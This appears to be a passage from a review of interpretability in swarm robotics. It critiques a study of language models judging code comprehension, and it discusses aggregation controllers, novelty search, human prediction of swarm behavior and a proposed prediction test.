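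Rong and colleagues asked nine language models the same questions. The most capable was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. For each piece of code, they compared whether the model had understood it with whether people had. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the pieces understood by the model that people also understood, and *R* is the share of the pieces understood by people that the model also understood. GPT-3.5 had the highest F1, at 72.7 percent. Rong and colleagues describe the models as partly aligned with human readers in general and most closely aligned with professionals.

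The F1 scores don't support this. In their results, people had understood 57 percent of the code (the paper also gives a figure of 82 percent, which doesn't fit its own table). A program that ignores the code and always answers "people will understand this" has a *P* of 57 percent and an *R* of 100 percent, so its F1 is 72.6. The best of the nine models was only 0.1 points better than this. The same problem affects the comparison between groups of readers. Several of the models, when scored on their summaries of the code, rated every piece as understandable, so their F1 scores show what a constant answer would get:

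| Readers | Constant answer | Best of nine models answering questions | Share of code the readers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 59.2 | 63.6 | 42% |
| Master's students | 65.4 | 66.7 | 49% |
| PhD students | 76.9 | 76.2 | 62% |
| Professionals | 86.4 | 87.4 | 76% |

The last column is derived from the constant answer's F1. The models' scores rise from undergraduates to professionals because professionals understood more of the code, which also raises the constant answer's score. The models scored at most about four points higher than a constant answer, and slightly lower than it for PhD students.

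A second measure, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model scores a piece of code that people understood higher than one they did not, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the nine models that answered the questions, AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.59. Rong and colleagues argue that mixing different groups of readers hides a real match between the models' scores and professionals' understanding. They also scored the models by comparing their summaries of the code with a stronger model's summary, and the highest AUC for professionals ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. These figures are too high by an unknown amount, because they chose each model's best result from many possible cutoffs. The scores may weakly match professionals' understanding, but there is no good evidence that they match students'.

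Telling a model to act as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably help. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 63.6 to 69.7 for undergraduates but fell from 86.7 to 71.9 for professionals, and the scores of most other capable models barely changed. Researchers therefore can't simulate beginners, the readers who most need simple controllers, just by telling a model to act like one.

A more capable language model would probably not solve the problem. If it can interpret nearly every controller, it will give nearly all of them the same score, which won't show which ones people can follow and which confuse them. Even a model that matched people's average score could make different mistakes, just as Jha and colleagues' prediction method and human observers did well on different behaviors.

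Rong and colleagues note that asking people and models the same questions is hard to automate, because somebody has to write new questions for every set of code. This is mostly not a problem for robot controllers, because running the controller in a simulator gives the correct next action in any situation. A researcher can generate as many prediction questions as needed and give the same ones to people and models.

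## From reading one robot's controller to predicting the swarm

The designer of a swarm usually wants to know what the group will do, such as whether the robots will gather, spread out or bring back food. Questions about one robot's next action don't test whether people can predict this. Ligot and colleagues point out that it is hard to write rules for individual robots that produce a desired group behavior. Predicting the group's behavior from such rules may be just as hard, and the experiments on trees, rules and diagrams did not ask people to do it.

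### Four numbers that gather a thousand robots

In 2014 Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, described about the smallest controller that a swarm could have. Each robot is a disk 7.4 cm across with two wheels and one sensor, which reports only whether another robot is straight ahead. The robot has no memory and does no arithmetic. Its controller consists of four fixed wheel speeds, given here as fractions of the maximum, with a minus sign for backward:

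| Robot straight ahead? | Left wheel | Right wheel | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.7 | −1 | Reverses clockwise around a circle of radius 14.45 cm, taking 8.4 s per lap |
| Yes | 1 | −1 | Spins clockwise on the spot |

Written as a rule list, this controller has two lines and one condition. A person can learn it in a minute and say what a robot will do next. It is much harder to predict what 40 of these robots will do together, since none of them ever drives toward another.

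They gather into one cluster. To see why, take one moving robot and one parked robot. As the moving robot reverses around its circle, its line of sight sweeps around until it touches the parked robot. It then spins until it loses sight of it. The center of its circle is always 14.45 cm to its left, so the spin shifts the center, and the shift is toward the parked robot. If *d* is the distance from the center of the circle to the parked robot, *R* the circle's radius and *r* the radius of a robot, the new distance is

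*d*′ = √(*d*² − 4*Rr*)

With these robots, 4*Rr* is about 213.9. Starting from 50 cm, the formula gives these steps:

| Lap | Distance before | Angle of the spin | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 cm | 9° | 47.8 cm |
| 2 | 47.8 cm | 10° | 45.5 cm |
| 3 | 45.5 cm | 10° | 43.1 cm |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 24.0 cm | 27° | 19.0 cm |

Below 21.85 cm the moving robot's circle reaches the parked robot, and Gauci and colleagues count the two as gathered. Gathering takes at most about 84 seconds. The calculation assumes the robot reacts instantly. In the simulator it checks its sensor ten times a second, and a spinning robot turns 29° between checks, so its path is rougher than the calculated one.

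If both robots move, the distance still shrinks until they meet, but Gauci and colleagues had to solve the equations numerically. They had no mathematical analysis for more than two robots, so they ran 100 simulations for each swarm size from 100 to 1,000 robots, in steps of 100. Every run ended with a single cluster. They also ran 30 trials with 40 real robots. After 15 minutes, all 40 robots were in one cluster in 27 trials, and 39 were in one cluster in two other trials. In the remaining trial, the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes later.

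Videos showed that a robot on the edge of a cluster tends to shift along the edge until it can see another cluster. As many robots do this, the whole cluster drifts toward the other one. Neither of the controller's two lines mentions clusters, and a reader who understood both perfectly would have little chance of predicting the drift.

Gauci and colleagues found their controller by testing all 194,481 combinations of 21 settings for each speed, with 100 simulations of ten robots per combination. Controllers that drove straight toward a visible robot did worse, which the researchers call somewhat counterintuitive.

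Seven years later, *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) proved that more than two robots don't always gather. If the robots start in pairs, back to back, with no robot in another's line of sight, every robot tries to reverse, and the two in each pair push against each other and stay where they are. The proof covers any swarm of more than three robots (if the number is odd, three of them block one another), and the pairs can be arbitrarily far apart.

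Real robots escape from such positions because their wheels slip and their collisions are never perfectly balanced. When Daymude and colleagues added random pushes to their simulations, small pushes barely delayed gathering, but many runs with strong pushes failed to gather within 300 seconds. Whether the swarm gets stuck therefore depends on friction and noise as well as on the four speeds.

Results for two robots can also be misleading about a group. Daymude and colleagues proved that a moving robot reaches a parked one sooner if its sensor covers a cone instead of a line, but in simulation this advantage shrank as the swarm grew.

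### Several group behaviors at one size

Changing the four speeds changes what the swarm does but not the size of the controller. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016) set out to find all the group behaviors that robots with this one sensor can produce. Their controller is a small neural network with four weights, which amount to four wheel speeds because the sensor has only two readings.

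They simulated 30 robots in a square, walled arena and let a search program generate controllers. The program didn't score them on a task. It rewarded each controller for making the group behave differently from the groups it had already seen:

novelty = (1/*k*) × [dist(*b*, *β*₁) + … + dist(*b*, *β*ₖ)]

Here *b* is a list of five measurements of the group, such as its average speed and how widely it is scattered. The *β*s are the *k* most similar lists seen so far, with *k* set to 15, and dist is the distance between two lists. The search produced 8,020 controllers. Brown and colleagues sorted them into clusters with similar measurements and watched a typical example from each. They found six kinds of behavior:

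| Group behavior | What the robots do |
|---|---|
| Cyclic pursuit | Form an evenly spaced, rotating circle |
| Aggregation | Spiral into one cluster |
| Dispersal | Spiral away from one another |
| Milling | Chase each other around without forming a perfect circle |
| Wall following | Spread out to the walls and slide along them |
| Random circling | Circle individually, with no group pattern |

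The controllers for all six have one condition and four numbers, so counting rules, conditions or parameters doesn't distinguish them. A simulatability test on a single robot probably wouldn't either, because predicting the next action always means looking up one of two lines. A designer could get excellent results on both measures and still not know whether the robots will gather or scatter.

The controller alone doesn't determine the behavior either. Brown and colleagues attribute wall following to the simulated arena, which has walls and no friction. They also admit that the boundaries between behaviors are subjective. When they sorted the controllers with a different method, they got many variants of cyclic pursuit and missed milling.

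Later work has tried to improve the search. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) uses people's preferences to guide it, without requiring them to know in advance which behaviors are possible. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues also aim to discover the behaviors automatically in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*. In this work, people judge behaviors that a simulation has already produced, so nobody has to foresee them from the controller.

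### What people can tell by watching a swarm

People are fairly good at recognizing a group behavior when they see it. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested how well people recognize swarms that are gathering, flocking or dispersing against background noise. Participants recognized all three well, and gathering was the easiest. For flocking, performance also depended on how long they watched.

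The same researchers, Walker, Lewis and Sycara, compared four swarm displays in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016). People who saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it predicted its future state as accurately as people who saw every robot. Two displays that showed only a few leader robots led to worse predictions.

This suggests that people forecast a swarm much as they would a single moving object, by extending its visible motion. *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (2023) fits this idea. Participants tracked a swarm on a screen until it disappeared, then clicked to estimate its movement. How the researchers controlled the swarm had little effect on how people perceived it. As with a single robot, watching a swarm does little to help people predict its behavior in new situations.

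*Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes an experiment closer to fault-finding. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk watched videos of drone swarms, judged whether a fault had occurred, identified the robots that were moving wrongly and rated their trust in the swarm.

Other experiments collected only subjective ratings. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to steer a simulated swarm around hazards and rated their own awareness of the situation on ten seven-point scales. In the observer study of *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), 90 people recruited online rated how warm and competent different swarms seemed. Given Hase and Bansal's results with explanations of neural networks, neither kind of rating can replace a test of whether people predict correctly.

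In all six studies, people worked from the swarm's behavior on a screen, apparently without seeing the robots' controller. The studies show how well an operator can follow a swarm, but not whether reading the robots' state machine helps a designer.

### Expert designers with and without ready-made parts

In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each invented a task for 20 robots, without knowing which design methods the researchers would compare. Each then designed controllers for two tasks that others had invented. For one, they could write any program they liked in C++. For the other, they had to build a state machine from AutoMoDe's 12 behaviors and conditions, within its limits on states and transitions.

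The students had four hours per task and a simulator, but no real robots. Afterwards, 20 real robots ran each controller ten times. Francesca and colleagues also tested an evolved neural network and Vanilla, the original AutoMoDe method, which searches for state machines made of the same parts.

Over the five tasks, the students' restricted state machines performed significantly better than Vanilla, which performed significantly better than both the neural network and the students' free programs. The researchers were surprised, because they had expected the restrictions to hold the students back. The students' restricted controllers outperformed their free ones mainly in two tasks, where the robots had to enter a shelter with a single open side or form a connected network over as large an area as possible. In the other three tasks, the two kinds of controller did about equally well.

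Francesca and colleagues explain this result the same way as for controllers found by a search: restricted controllers lose less performance on real robots. The ready-made parts also saved work, because five of the six behaviors already include obstacle avoidance, which a student writing in C++ had to program or copy from earlier code within the four hours. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that people understand small state machines better.

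The students also didn't need to predict anything, because they could run the simulation, watch the swarm and keep any change that helped. Someone can get a good controller this way without being able to explain it.

In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, Chocolate, the method that Ligot and colleagues later compared with Maple, outperformed the students' restricted controllers. Chocolate has the same parts and limits as the students had, but a better search algorithm than Vanilla. The search uses only the score from each simulated run and has no understanding of the swarm. Because it still beat experts who could read their controllers, a swarm's performance is weak evidence of how well the designer understood it.

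The comparison between the students' two ways of working is also less certain than the tests suggest. Each task had one free controller and one restricted controller, designed by different people, so there were only five pairs. Running each controller ten times shows how well that controller works, but not how well another student would have done. Even if the restricted controller had won all five pairs, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of either type winning all five if there were no real difference between them. Francesca and colleagues also caution that five people from one research group can't represent swarm experts in general.

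Named parts may still narrow the gap between reading one robot and predicting the group. Words such as "attraction" hint at what the group will do, whereas Gauci's four numbers don't. Francesca and colleagues give an example of a state machine in the language that the students used:

| State | When it changes state |
|---|---|
| Attraction | On black floor: go to Stop |
| Stop | On gray floor: go to Attraction. Otherwise, with probability 0.25 at each step: go to Attraction |

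A robot takes ten steps a second, and on a black patch it leaves Stop after four steps on average. It then moves for one step, is still on black floor and stops again, so it creeps across the patch, moving about one step in five. The table also doesn't show whether the swarm ends up on the patch, since robots can attract one another into a cluster on the gray floor instead. A reader would probably expect the robots to gather on the patch and stay there, so even a controller this small is easy to misread, both for one robot and for the swarm.

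### What a test of swarm prediction would need

A direct test would give people the written controller, the number of robots, the arena and the starting positions, and ask them to predict what the group will do. No published experiment seems to have done this, although one may exist under another name. Walker and colleagues scored predictions by people who watched a swarm, and Francesca and colleagues had people write controllers, but neither study asked anyone to predict a swarm's behavior from a written controller.

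The questions could follow the same pattern as those for a single robot. Gauci's controller already has known answers for several:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 40 robots start at random places in an arena of 4 by 2.25 meters. Where are they after 15 minutes? | Nearly always in one cluster |
| What if the sensor reached only 30 percent of the way across the starting area? | Almost nothing would change, in simulations with 100 robots |
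| What if the robots drove straight toward any robot they saw? | They would gather less well, even with the best choice of the other two speeds |
| True or false: with perfect motion and no noise, the swarm gathers from any starting positions | False, because back-to-back pairs can block each other |

Since the outcome can vary between runs, participants should give probabilities. A common way to score these is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens in a share *q* of runs, a person who states probability *p* has an average score of

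(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and lower is better. For an event that happens in 90 percent of runs, a person who says 90 percent averages 0.09, one who is certain averages 0.10, and one who says 50 percent averages 0.25.

The test also needs a group that knows only what the robots can sense and do, because researchers often design swarms to gather, and people could often be right by guessing "they gather." Using equal numbers of Brown's controllers from each of the six kinds of behavior could solve this problem, since guessing would then be right about 17 percent of the time. Those controllers are all the same size, so a second set of AutoMoDe state machines, with one to four states, could show whether size matters. Asking the same people to predict a single robot's next action would show how far a good score on one task carries over to the other.

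Reading a swarm's controller can reveal failures that simulations miss, because a simulation only covers the situations that somebody thinks to run. All of Gauci's large simulations started from random positions, and all ended in a single cluster. Daymude and colleagues found the deadlock by reasoning from the controller, using the fact that a robot that sees nothing always reverses. This is probably the best argument for a small controller in a swarm, though it comes from a few specialists working on a mathematical proof. An experiment could test it with ordinary designers by giving all of them a working simulator and half of them the controller as well, then counting how many runs each group needs to find starting positions from which the swarm fails.
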